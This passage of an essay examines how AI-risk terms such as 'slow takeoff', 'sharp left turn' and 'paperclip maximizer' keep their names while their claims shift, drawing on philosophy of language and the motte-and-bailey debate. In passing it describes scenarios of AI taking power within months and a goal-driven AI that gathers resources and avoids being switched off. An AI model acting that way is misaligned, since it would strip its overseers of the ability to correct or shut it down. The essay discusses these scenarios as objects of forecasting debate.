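Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful. AI developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. He also argued that if one system could improve itself beyond control in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have got there first. This argument holds if developers push hard on every promising approach, but Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes that received little of the money then going into transport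 and weapons. He thought a similar prototype could appear in AI even if companies had already spent a trillion dollars on the field.

### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Christiano treated world output as an indicator of other large effects of AI, including military advantage. Yudkowsky thought it mostly measured what regulators allow. Companies could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but needed years to get permission to sell it. Governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they do not. A company with an AI capable of ending the world might use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

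Christiano thought it improbable that every country would block everything. There was plenty left to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. When he and Yudkowsky returned to the point in the comments under the transcript, Christiano said he was happy to use a measure other than money or test scores, but would be sceptical if Yudkowsky could not propose one.

Other critics point out that people trying to prevent a catastrophe care most about the moment after which they no longer can, and that this moment may come before output rises. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction that wanted to seize power might pay for it. These critics also cite European empires, which ruled most of the Americas by 1700, when world output was still close to its old trend. The example is disputed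 because the population of the United Kingdom had been growing by about 0.4% a year since 1500, almost three times as fast as in the previous five centuries, so anyone who looked at the right country could have seen a change coming. This suggests tracking the output of the leading countries instead of the world's, but that doesn't help if an AI takes power in months.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy instead defined takeoff by what AI is able to do, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson thought there was an even chance of this taking less than three years. The definition excludes the delays Yudkowsky complained about, because a task counts once AI could do it, whether or not anyone allows it to. Its drawback is that nobody can look up the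 figure in national accounts.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each accepted one early sign as favouring the other. Christiano offered a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like the start of Christiano's forecast if AI was clearly the cause. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano settled on 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by two to one, and it concerns how soon AI would master mathematics, not whether a jump would come at the end. World output has not come near 10% growth, so the economic half of the disagreement is still open.

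### Arnold asks people to stop

Raymond Arnold, who was later heavily involved in the dispute over "paperclip" and "squiggle", objected to "slow" from the start, proposing "smooth" and "sharp" in the comments on Christiano's 2018 forum post. He tried again in September 2024 with *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

Arnold wrote that he had long assumed "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that took more calendar time. He thought the confusion had spread partly because Christiano expected takeoff to be both smooth and fairly distant. Arnold himself weakly expected smooth takeoffs to come earlier on average, because in a smooth takeoff people use AI to improve AI from an early stage, whereas a sharp one suggests that nobody seriously did so until near the end. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about which kind would probably come first, but both thought the wording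 was easy to misunderstand.

About six and a half years after his first request, he complained that people were still using "slow". He thought the misunderstanding had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong, and he feared it would now mislead policymakers who were just starting to pay attention. Besides "smooth" and "sharp", he was willing to accept "soft" and "hard", which had a longer history, and people were less likely to mishear "hard" than "sharp" as "short". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they had too many syllables.

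"Soft" and "hard" were available. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 argument, used them for Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions. But Arnold had not chosen between his two pairs. He had tried to write the post three years earlier, but got stuck on that choice and published nothing. When a reader told him that anyone trying to change the vocabulary should pick one option, he agreed and opened a poll. The poll soon offered nine pairs, including "gradual/abrupt" and "predictable/unpredictable".

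### What his readers objected to

Some readers thought "slow" was correct, because the slow curve on the graph in Arnold's post is less steep and steepness represents speed. One reader compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight arrives later, but it is faster. This reader also suspected that people were confused about the underlying ideas, and that new words would not help much.

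Someone replied with an example of a different trip. Suppose a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, and you say that the fastest flight arrives at five and the slowest at two. The friend will be baffled. People who discuss AI forecasts are nearly always asking how soon, so they hear "fast" as "soon". The first reader still thought takeoff was more like delivering an ice cream cake, where what matters is the time on the road, but accepted that the reply had made the terminology look worse.

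Arnold's replacements had their own problems. To one reader, "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggested that ordinary people would have time to notice and respond, but a smooth takeoff might still seem very abrupt to them. Others said they had more important questions than whether takeoff would be smooth. Suppose the first AI able to transform the world needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train, and the first superintelligence needs 10³⁴, about three times as many. Progress from one to the other could be smooth, with each larger model a little better than the last, and might still take only a year. If no one could afford that much computing until 2060, the takeoff would be smooth and short but also distant.

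"Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would describe how long the takeoff lasts, but they sound too much like "long timelines" and "short timelines", which usually refer to how far off powerful AI is. Arnold joked that he might have accepted them if "takeoff" and "timelines" didn't both have two syllables and start with T.

One reader raised a more basic objection, that every proposal was a pair of opposites. One person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and another if it lasts more than six months, and they may measure from different starting points. This reader preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them, such as the time governments would have between the first AI that alarms senior officials and the first AIs that could seize power together. Another reader suggested naming the unit, as in "days-long takeoff" or "months-long takeoff".

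Naming the unit of time is the best of these suggestions for anyone talking to outsiders. A minister can tell that a "years-long takeoff" won't take decades without having read Christiano. But the phrase leaves out when the takeoff starts, and it can't replace Christiano's test, which is about the order of events. World A and a world that drifts upwards for five years and then jumps might both have a "years-long takeoff", although only World A gives the warning that Christiano predicted.

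### The terms people use now

Arnold's second request has not ended the use of "slow" either, though too few recent texts bear on it to show how common each term is. A reader who commented on the post, probably during LessWrong's review of 2024 posts in the winter of 2025–26, agreed with him that unclear terms do harm, but still took "fast" to mean a steep curve. The reader proposed two separate pairs of terms, "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff itself and "soon" or "late" for when it begins.

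Other writers have moved towards describing takeoff with quantities. A June 2025 forum post that links to Arnold's is about graphing economic growth rates, or the time until people surround the sun with solar collectors. In a paper from the same year, Davidson and Houlden ask how "quick and big" an intelligence explosion would be. But Lermen uses "fast takeoff" without qualification in a piece complaining that people misuse a different term.

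A recent essay on why people disagree about AI risk keeps the old terms "fast" and "slow" but redefines them by how quickly physical technology, such as batteries and robots, advances. In its scenario, AI can do all the intellectual work of science by 2028. On the "fast" view, technologies that would have taken centuries then follow within months or less. On the "slow" view, which the essay puts in quotation marks, they take years. The essay adds that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only a modest boost to research. A newcomer would probably think "slow takeoff" described these sceptics' view.

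People also still use Christiano's own definition, and it still gives results that sound backwards. When someone on social media quoted it and announced that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff, a forum user replied that the takeoff would be fast by this definition, because superintelligence now seemed only a few years away and the economy would have too little time to double first.

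## Why a name outlives its first claim

Even people who agree that "slow takeoff" is misleading have a reason to keep using it, since everyone else does. Suppose two writers about to discuss takeoff must each choose between the old name and a better new one. If both use the old name, the conversation is worth 2 to each of them. If both use the new name, it is worth 3, because they spend less time on misunderstandings. If they choose different names, they misunderstand each other and the conversation is worth 0.

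| | The other writer uses the old name | The other writer uses the new name |
|---|---|---|
| You use the old name | 2 each | 0 |
| You use the new name | 0 | 3 each |

When both use the old name, neither gains by switching alone, since that turns a 2 into a 0. Let p be the probability that the other writer will switch. Switching is then worth 3p on average and staying is worth 2(1 − p), so switching pays only if

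3p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 0.4.

A writer who has seen the old name a hundred times and the new one twice will probably estimate p to be far below 0.4, and so will keep using the old name. This gives the next person another reason to use it too.

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis analysed situations of this kind, such as drivers choosing a side of the road. People often solve them by repeating what worked last time. Each success strengthens the expectation of another, producing what Lewis called "a metastable self-perpetuating system of preferences, expectations, and actions". That system need not be the best one available. In an example Lewis took from Rousseau, hunters can eat well by catching a stag together, but the hunt fails if anyone deserts. If they are used to hunting rabbits separately, each has a good reason to continue, although all of them would prefer stag.

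The same reasoning helps explain Cunningham's finding that most newly coined terms are never reused. A new name starts with one user, so nobody expects to encounter it.

### Arnold's problem

Arnold's campaign against "slow takeoff" was also harder because he offered two replacements, and his poll soon offered nine. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the other person will give up "slow". With one replacement, switching is worth 1.5 on average and staying is worth 1, so you should switch. With two equally popular replacements, your chance of picking the same one as the other person falls to a quarter, and switching is worth only 0.75. With nine, you would have to be about 86% sure that the other person was giving up "slow" for switching to make sense.

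A government can avoid this problem by setting a date for everyone to switch, as Sweden's did in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right, but nobody has that authority over a web forum.

Switching is probably easier than these numbers suggest, because someone can write "smooth takeoff, which people also call slow takeoff" and most readers will understand. If a mismatch is worth 1 instead of 0, switching is the better choice once p is above a third. Some of Arnold's readers also denied that "smooth" was any better than "slow". They kept "slow" because they liked it, so their choice wasn't a coordination problem.

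This explains why people keep a word, but not how they come to mean different things by it. In an example from Lewis, I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's success fits both the rule that I ring back and the rule that the original caller does, so it doesn't settle who should ring back today.

"Slow takeoff" had the same problem. As Arnold noted, Christiano expected takeoff to be both smooth and fairly distant, so a newcomer who read him could take "slow" to mean either "smooth" or "distant". Only someone who expected a smooth takeoff soon would have to choose between the two meanings. Two people can both say "slow takeoff" and believe they understand each other while meaning different things.

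### Critics need the name too

Critics have to tell readers what they are rejecting, and the quickest way is to name it. In 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's page for the sharp left turn listed twelve posts. Eight had the name in their titles, and Soares had written only one of those. Another was Pope's attack, which argued that evolution is no evidence for the sharp left turn. A third was a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose title quoted Pope's in full. The forum's voters scored Byrnes's review, which rejected the evolution analogy, higher than Soares's original post.

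People who object to the name itself also have to repeat it, as Arnold did with "slow takeoff" and Lermen did with "recursive self-improvement". Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff avoided "slow" and "fast", terms he disliked, but Scott Alexander used them to explain the report's graphs to a wider audience in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, presumably because his readers knew them.

Critics can state their claim without using the name. Millidge's title, *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, states his view and doesn't mention a turn. But his post is not among the twelve on the forum's "sharp left turn" page, so readers who look up the term there will not find one of the main arguments against the idea.

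Criticism keeps a name familiar, but it doesn't keep people using it to make claims. Chemists who wrote against phlogiston kept the word in print, and it came to name a mistake. Some people, however, still defend a version of the "sharp left turn", and its critics have made the name familiar to their readers. Critics may also help preserve the strong reading, which includes a sudden jump. Pope argued at length against the jump, so someone who first meets the scenario in his post will think it includes one, although Byrnes later defended the scenario without it.

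### Old titles and old addresses

Authors rarely retitle what they have published, and websites avoid changing a page's address because that would break other people's links. The people who ran the LessWrong wiki could change an entry's title whenever they liked, and they renamed "Paperclip Maximizer" to "Squiggle Maximizer". On GreaterWrong, which mirrors LessWrong, the entry's web address still contains "paperclip-maximizer".

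By October 2025, two and a half years after the renaming, the LessWrong Wiki also had a separate entry called "Paperclip maximizer", which linked to the squiggle entry and listed Yudkowsky first among its editors. It defines the maximizer as an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts. The definition leaves open how the AI got this goal, so it fits both the outer-alignment and the inner-alignment story.

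Old pages also keep the old claims available. Someone who follows a 2026 link to Soares's post finds the claim he made in 2022. This is useful for checking what he wrote, but a hurried reader may mistake it for his current view or for the view of whoever supplied the link.

Archives explain much less about why the name "recursive self-improvement" has lasted, since many engineers probably picked it up from colleagues and company announcements rather than from Yudkowsky's post. An archive makes a name easy to find, but people still need a reason to look for it. Libraries hold many books about phlogiston, for example, and nobody has revived it.

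### Does the subject change with the claim?

People can have good reasons to keep a name and still be wrong to treat the old and new claims as being about the same thing. Whether they are wrong depends partly on how names work.

On one view, associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, a name stands for a description and refers to whatever fits it. "Aristotle" might mean "the man who taught Alexander the Great". "Sharp left turn" would then mean something like "the point where an AI's capabilities leap ahead in every field and its alignment fails". Removing the leap changes the description, so anyone who still used the name would be talking about something else.

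Saul Kripke rejected this view in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. According to *Kripke*, a set of notes on the lectures, he complained that Frege used "sense" both for what a name means and for how people settle what it refers to. In Kripke's alternative, someone names a thing in a "baptism", by pointing at it or describing it, and the name then passes from person to person. Holton (2005) explains in a course handout that each learner intends to refer to whoever the previous speaker was referring to. According to a passage quoted in *Kripke's theory of reference*, someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other physicists. Similarly, if Aristotle never taught Alexander, people who believe he did are wrong about Aristotle, but they are still talking about him.

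Defenders of the description theory can choose a safer description, such as "the person widely believed to have taught Alexander". Kripke answered this and several other replies, and the argument continues. But his account explains very well how people can learn that they were wrong about something while still talking about the same thing.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about science. Newtonian physicists defined kinetic energy as half of mass times velocity squared, and Einstein's physics made that definition false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. In his blog post *Two Interesting Comments* (2014), Putnam insisted that the quantity physicists had been referring to had always equalled Einstein's formula, not the old one. Physicists had corrected the definition but were still referring to the same quantity.

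It helped that Newton's formula was nearly right wherever people had used it. For an airliner at 250 metres a second, it differs from Einstein's by about one part in two trillion. At 90% of the speed of light, Einstein's figure is more than three times Newton's, but Newton had nothing that fast to measure. Putnam wrote in *Realism and Reason* that earlier theories are very often limiting cases of later ones, and that this is why scientific terms can keep their reference through most changes of theory.

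### Naming something that hasn't happened

Nobody has ever observed an AI take a sharp left turn, so the term can't have been coined to describe an observed case. Kinetic energy, by contrast, existed before anyone defined it.

People can sometimes name things they have not observed. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune close to that place. Even if he had been wrong about its size or distance, he would still have been talking about Neptune, because a real planet was pulling on Uranus. He later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, which people called Vulcan, but no such planet exists.

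Unlike Neptune, a future event has had no effect on the people who name it. Only their description connects the name to the event, so if they change the description, nothing else keeps the subject the same. *Causal historical theory of reference*, an encyclopedia article, describes a version of Kripke's theory in which a baptism can be "a baptism of nothing". This explains how people could pass on the name "Vulcan", but it doesn't establish whether two people who expect different futures are talking about the same event.

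A defender of "sharp left turn" could reply that Soares did have an example to point to, human beings. The name would then mean "whatever happened to our ancestors, if it happens to an AI". This reading fits part of his dispute with Pope, who agreed that humans had gone through a sharp left turn but gave a different cause.

When Soares and Pope apply the name to AI, they need to know which future events would be of the same kind. Soares's theory picks out intelligence general enough to be dangerous, while Pope's picks out the sudden preservation of learning that used to die with each animal. An AI could have that level of intelligence without any sudden change in how learning is preserved. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell raises a related difficulty for Putnam. He argues that because Putnam gave up the idea that substances have essences, he no longer has a general account of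 what makes two samples the same substance, and so cannot guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. Forecasters have a harder problem than chemists because they have no second sample to compare with the first.

Yudkowsky introduced "recursive self-improvement" by describing a loop, and he rejected a wider meaning when a reader raised it in 2008. AI does now help to build AI, and anyone can point to it. But someone who calls a coding assistant in 2026 recursive self-improvement is applying the old name to something Yudkowsky deliberately excluded.

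### Strawson's objection and Cappelen's reply

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's proposal to replace vague concepts with exact ones that would be more useful to science. Strawson thought this left the original questions unanswered, like offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2021) notes that the worry applies to any proposal to give an existing word a new meaning.

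Suppose an investor has read about an AI that rewrites itself and far surpasses humans, and asks an executive whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The executive says it has, because AI writes 80% of the company's code. This is true in the broad sense of the term, but the investor still doesn't know whether any AI is about to far surpass humans.

In his 2018 book *Fixing Language*, Herman Cappelen replied to Strawson that a word can come to apply to different things while people keep discussing the same topic, because topics are less fine-grained than definitions. Cogburn, in a 2019 review of the book, uses salad as an example. Someone can complain about the Jell-O in American salads of the 1970s while ordering shaved fennel with frozen parmesan, and everyone at the table will understand that both remarks are about salad.

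Another philosopher, Tim Sundell, asked what keeps the topic the same when a word's use changes. If two people use "family" for different sets of households, one can say that families have some feature, the other can deny it, and both can be right, so it is hard to see what they disagree about. Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, answered that later uses of a word continue the topic because they grew out of earlier ones, much as a society can last for centuries although all its members are replaced. He thought it a mistake to look for one ingredient that stays the same throughout, and added that continuity also depends on the people in the conversation and the interests of whoever is interpreting them. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, objected that history and use are not enough to explain why the topic stays the same, and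 that only shared concepts can.

Cappelen's reply works reasonably well for the names in AI risk. Lermen and the engineers he criticizes are having a real argument about AI that improves AI, and it would be pedantic to deny that they share a topic. But evidence for one claim about a topic isn't necessarily evidence for another. A study that finds lettuce salads are low in calories doesn't show that Jell-O salads are too. Similarly, the executive's 80% supports the claim that AI speeds up programming but gives very little support to the claim that progress will run away.

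How much continuity people need also depends on what they are doing. McPherson and Plunkett defend a similar view. They use "topic continuity" to cover several things worth preserving, including smooth communication and whatever matters to the participants, and they hold that the importance of each varies with the context. Two friends chatting about recursive self-improvement can get by if their meanings roughly overlap, but the investor needs to know which claim the executive is making.

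Cappelen also doubts that anyone can control what words mean. He points out that a single English word is used in billions of separate speech events, and nobody has much influence over the total. "Squiggle maximizer" is used far less often, yet the people who ran the wiki could not get others to adopt it.

### Why "atom" did no harm

The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and at the start of the nineteenth century the chemist John Dalton thought atoms had no parts. Physicists kept the name after they discovered the electron in 1897 and the atomic nucleus in 1911. McPherson and Plunkett use the atom as a clear example of people changing their views without changing the topic.

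Chemists kept the word "atom" and dropped "phlogiston" partly by choice. Cogburn, drawing on W. V. Quine, explains that they could in principle have said that atoms didn't exist, and that phlogiston did exist and had turned out to be the outer electrons that take part in chemical bonds. Either way of talking could have described the same discoveries.

Keeping the name "atom" was harmless mainly because chemists' calculations still worked. Two grams of hydrogen combine with about sixteen grams of oxygen to make eighteen grams of water, whether or not atoms have parts. Physicists could also keep studying atoms while they argued about them, so the argument did not depend on the definition. Physicists announced the change so widely that nobody now concludes from the name that an atom cannot be split.

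"Slow takeoff" fails on the last point, since Arnold complained that people hear "slow" and conclude that there is plenty of time. The old conclusion about "recursive self-improvement" no longer follows from the new claim. Yudkowsky expected his loop either to exceed human intelligence quickly or to die out, but a company whose engineers use coding assistants may just get faster at programming.

The paperclip maximizer is the closest parallel to the atom. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whether somebody gave it that goal or it learned the goal in training, so that lesson still holds when the scenario is restated. But the remedy of writing a better goal would help only if somebody gave the AI its goal.

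## The motte-and-bailey worry, premise by premise

Suppose the investor from the last section objects that no AI is redesigning itself, and the executive replies that she only meant AI writes most of the company's code. A month later she tells a shareholders' meeting that recursive self-improvement has begun and that rivals soon won't be able to catch up. The investor would probably call this a motte-and-bailey. That accusation is serious because it suggests that the executive is using a safe claim to protect one she can't defend, but people often make it without checking whether it fits.

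### The castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) named the manoeuvre after a kind of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey was the desirable land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. The defenders withdrew to the motte when attackers came in force and returned to the bailey when the attackers gave up. The bailey stands for a claim that people want to hold but can't easily defend, and the motte for one that they can defend but don't much care about.

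Shackel, a philosopher, was attacking postmodernism, and one of his examples came from the Sokal affair. In 1996 a cultural studies journal published a parody by the physicist Alan Sokal that dismissed the idea of a world whose properties don't depend on human beings. After Sokal revealed the hoax, the literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science think "of course the world is real" and that people construct only the vocabularies they describe it with. Shackel called this a retreat from an exciting falsehood to a trivial truth. But the bold claim came from a hoaxer and the safe one from Fish, so the example doesn't show anyone holding both. Another of Shackel's examples does: the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called a book *The Social Construction of Reality* and then explained early on that they meant the construction of beliefs.

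Shackel thought that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey was "invariably fatal" to it. The blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) cites this as an example of a strong claim complicated by obscurities in his account. A simpler problem is that the diagnosis shows only that people have defended a bold claim badly, and the claim could still be true. A geologist who dodged every objection to continental drift would still have been right that continents move.

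Shackel later corrected people who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims, while a fallacy is a bad argument. It also doesn't require equivocation, because people can move from the bold claims to the safe ones without using any word in two senses. Such a doctrine makes bad arguments easy, though, and the crudest is to argue for the safe claim and conclude that the bold one is true.

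The blogger Scott Alexander did much to spread the term. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), he described a motte-and-bailey as something a person does, and added that whoever retreats to the safe claim insists they meant only that all along. One of his examples was "the singularity". Some people predict it with certainty because the word only means a time when technology is too different to imagine, but otherwise use it for a specific intelligence-explosion scenario. Alexander thought the tactic works because people usually debate "vague clouds of ideas" instead of specific propositions.

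### Four premises

Take "the midnight blackout" again, the invented name for AI-run power grids failing together. A campaigner sometimes uses it to mean that all grids will fail at once without warning, and sometimes to mean only that some grids will share a fault. A critic who accuses the campaigner of a motte-and-bailey needs four premises:

1. The label has a strong reading and a weak reading.
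2. The campaigner's arguments support only the weak reading. (Two neighbouring operators had the same software fault in the same week.)
3. The campaigner's recommendation needs the strong reading. (The government should take AI off every grid by Christmas.)
4. The campaigner moves between the readings under challenge. (An engineer objects that the grids buy software from six suppliers. The campaigner answers, "I only said that some grids share faults", and repeats the demand the next morning.)

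If one of these is false, the critic may still have something to complain about, but it won't be a motte-and-bailey.

| Premise that fails | Example | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong and weak readings | The only other use of "midnight blackout" is a local paper's nickname for planned overnight power cuts. | A harmless ambiguity, which one question clears up |
| 2. Arguments support only the weak reading | An audit finds the same fatal and undetectable bug in the software of all six suppliers. | An argument that succeeds |
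| 3. Recommendation needs the strong reading | The campaigner asks only that neighbouring operators tell each other about faults. | An idle strong claim, which may be false but which nothing depends on |
| 4. The same speaker moves | The campaigner always makes the strong claim, and a professor who also uses the name always makes the weak one. | A disagreement between two people |

### Objections to the first three premises

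A critic can find a strong and a weak reading of almost any claim. "Smoking causes cancer" could mean that every smoker gets cancer or that smoking raises the risk, but nobody accuses doctors of secretly meaning the first. A critic who alleges a motte-and-bailey should be able to quote someone asserting the strong reading, because otherwise the critic may have invented it.

The premise that the arguments support only the weak reading is too strict as it stands. The strong claim includes the weak one, so proof of the weak claim usually makes the strong one likelier. Say a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that all grids will fail together without warning, and a 50% chance that at least some will share a fault. The reader then learns for certain that some will. If that is all the reader learns, the chance of the strong claim becomes

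0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10.

The chance that the strong claim is true has doubled from 5% to 10%, so the campaigner can fairly say that the evidence helps. But the reader still thinks it nine times as likely that only the weak claim is true (90% against 10% now, 45% against 5% before). The news ruled out the possibility that no grids would share a fault, but it didn't show how bad the fault would be. A careful critic would therefore say that the arguments give the strong claim some support but leave it unlikely.

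A recommendation may also be sound even if the strong claim is improbable. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. If a total blackout would cost $500 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, a $5 billion programme that halves the chance prevents $25 billion of losses on average. A campaigner who argues this way doesn't need a motte, because an engineer who calls a total blackout unlikely hasn't contradicted the campaigner. The two can still argue about whether 10% is right and whether the programme would work. The worry returns if the campaigner gives engineers the 10% figure but talks to newspapers as if the blackout were certain.

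### Sotala's case against making the accusation

Most of the dispute is about whether the same speaker moves between the readings. In *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, Kaj Sotala, who writes on LessWrong, agrees that people do this. But he couldn't remember any discussion that the accusation had improved, and could remember several that it had made worse.

Sotala imagines someone who says that LessWrong's kind of rationality means basing all your thinking on explicit calculations. He answers with links to articles in which its supporters also recommend emotion and intuition. The other person replies that those articles are just the motte. More links can't help, because the other person will count them as more motte. Honest and dishonest members of the group would both deny the crazy claim, so the accuser can't use the denial to tell them apart.

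The hardest case for Sotala is a group with three kinds of members. Some always make a sensible claim, some always make a crazy one, and some make the crazy claim but defend the sensible one when challenged. An accuser who quotes the members who switch is right about them. But a member who has only ever made the sensible claim will find that very hard to prove, since people seldom sort themselves into named factions. Even named factions could be part of the motte-and-bailey. Sotala mentions that the youth organizations of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parties do. This is probably partly deliberate and partly because their members are young, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is deliberate.

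Sotala recommends great caution in making the accusation, because accusers may put themselves in a position where nothing could change their minds. He doesn't rule it out entirely.

One reader replied that it is a mistake to hold everyone who uses a name responsible for everything anyone has said under it. On this view, the charge is fair only when the same person shifts position within one work, or between works that are supposed to agree. I think this is the right rule for accusing a person. The accuser has to show a bold statement, a retreat and a return, all from that person, who can then dispute any of them.

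Other readers suggested asking whether the accused would tell their own group that the crazy claim is false. If they disown it only in private, that is some reason for suspicion, though people can have other motives for not quarrelling with their friends. Another reader pointed out that anyone who answers strangers whenever their reputation is at stake will spend a lot of time doing it.

Moving between readings doesn't prove dishonesty either. One reader admitted doing it in their own head far more often than was comfortable, and described the switch as "a very faint feeling". Someone like that might notice the switch if a friend asked which claim they meant, but would probably get defensive if the friend shouted "motte and bailey".

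### The mirror image

Alexander credited a friend with noticing that the motte-and-bailey has a mirror image, which he called weak-manning. To weak-man a group is to attack a view that some of its members really hold but that doesn't represent the rest, such as by treating the most violent believers as typical of a religion. A motte-and-bailey replaces the claim at issue with one that is easier to defend, while weak-manning replaces it with one that is easier to attack. (Alexander calls the easily defended claim "strong". Here the strong claim is the one that asserts more, which usually makes it harder to defend.)

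The campaigner can therefore accuse the engineer of attacking a claim only cranks believe, and the engineer can accuse the campaigner of hiding behind one nobody disputes. Both complaints can sound reasonable if the label covers both claims and nobody has said which one they are discussing. A complaint of misrepresentation can also be a tactic. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, a paper on pseudoscience, warns that a skilled pseudoscientist may switch between versions of a theory and then accuse critics of misrepresenting it.

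Counting how people use "the midnight blackout" in print can settle part of this. If most of them mean a total failure, the engineer isn't singling out a fringe view, but the count doesn't show what this particular campaigner meant. Alexander's answer was that if it is at all difficult to tell who is doing what, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier, because the two sides never settled what they were debating. Sotala thought this was often good advice, but it is less useful to someone defending a group that other people will judge them by anyway.

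### Can a community do it when no member does?

Shackel regarded a motte-and-bailey as a doctrine, not an argument. He held that critics can therefore fairly blame people who declare their adherence to the doctrine, even if some of them defend only the safe claims and others advance only the bold ones. The bold adherents benefit from the cover that the cautious ones provide. Sotala's sensible member would dislike being open to blame on these grounds.

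A group can adopt a combination of positions that no member holds. This can happen, for example, when three experts write a joint report on the midnight blackout and settle each question by majority vote.

| | Does the evidence support only the weak claim? | Would a ban need the strong claim? | Should there be a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes |
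| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three experts is consistent. Ana opposes a ban because she thinks the evidence doesn't establish the strong claim, Ben thinks the weak claim is enough to justify a ban, and Chloe thinks the evidence does establish the strong claim. But their report recommends a ban while stating that the evidence doesn't support the claim needed to justify one. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If a spokesperson then quotes the cautious finding to scientists and the ban to journalists, it will look like one person's motte-and-bailey, even though no one on the panel has changed position.

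Readers can fairly hold the three experts to a report they all signed. Members of a web forum or a research field have no such shared document, and people who use the same label may never have agreed on what it commits them to, so it is hard to say that they have declared support for a doctrine. The better complaint against a loose community is that its label misleads readers, who take the evidence from one writer and the conclusion from another. This can do as much damage as deliberate trickery, but the remedy is clearer writing, and there may be nobody to blame unless people stay silent about claims they should challenge. One of Sotala's readers was suspicious of moderates who gain from their allies' wild claims and never challenge them, and compared this to "good cop, bad cop".

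### Gaia and honest retreat

Scientists had a long argument of this kind about the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed in the early 1970s. They proposed that living things regulate the Earth's atmosphere "by and for the biosphere". In 1989 James Kirchner, an environmental scientist, argued that the name covered several different hypotheses. Bauman (1998), in *The Feasibility of a Testable Gaia Hypothesis*, lists the four that he distinguished:

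- Coevolutionary Gaia: life affects its environment, and the environment affects how life evolves.
- Homeostatic Gaia: the effects of life on the environment are mainly stabilizing.
- Geophysiological Gaia: the biosphere is like a single immense organism.
- Optimizing Gaia: life manipulates the environment in ways that make it favourable for life.

Kirchner also split homeostatic Gaia in two. In the weak version, the main interactions between life and its surroundings are stabilizing. In the strong version, they also make the Earth significantly more stable than it would be without life. He thought that coevolutionary Gaia was true but had been obvious since at least 1844, and that optimizing Gaia was too ill-defined to test.

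Some of the evidence for Gaia supports only the mildest of these claims. The air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Lovelock took this as a sign that life regulates the atmosphere. According to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell answers that it shows only that life affects its environment. Even if life has helped to keep the planet habitable, this could be "a happy by-product" with no regulating mechanism behind it, as *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* points out.

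The difference matters in practice too. Tyrrell feared that people who believe in Gaia would expect the planet to repair any damage they do. Such repair would require powerful regulation, not just some influence. Other scientists conclude the opposite, that people should be careful with living things because the regulation may depend on them.

Kirchner complained that Lovelock could count almost anything as support. Lovelock cited both the long stability of the environment and life's survival of the rise of oxygen, which Kirchner considered the most destabilizing thing life had ever done. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, warned that a search for confirming examples of such a flexible idea "will always succeed". He preferred to test specific versions. If life tightly regulates the atmosphere, for example, plants and soils should respond strongly to extra carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide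 had risen by about 35% since pre-industrial times, but the land's uptake of carbon had changed by only about 2%. Changes of 3–4% in the flows between air, sea and land could have prevented the rise. The weak response is strong evidence against tight regulation on human timescales, but it doesn't bear on coevolutionary Gaia.

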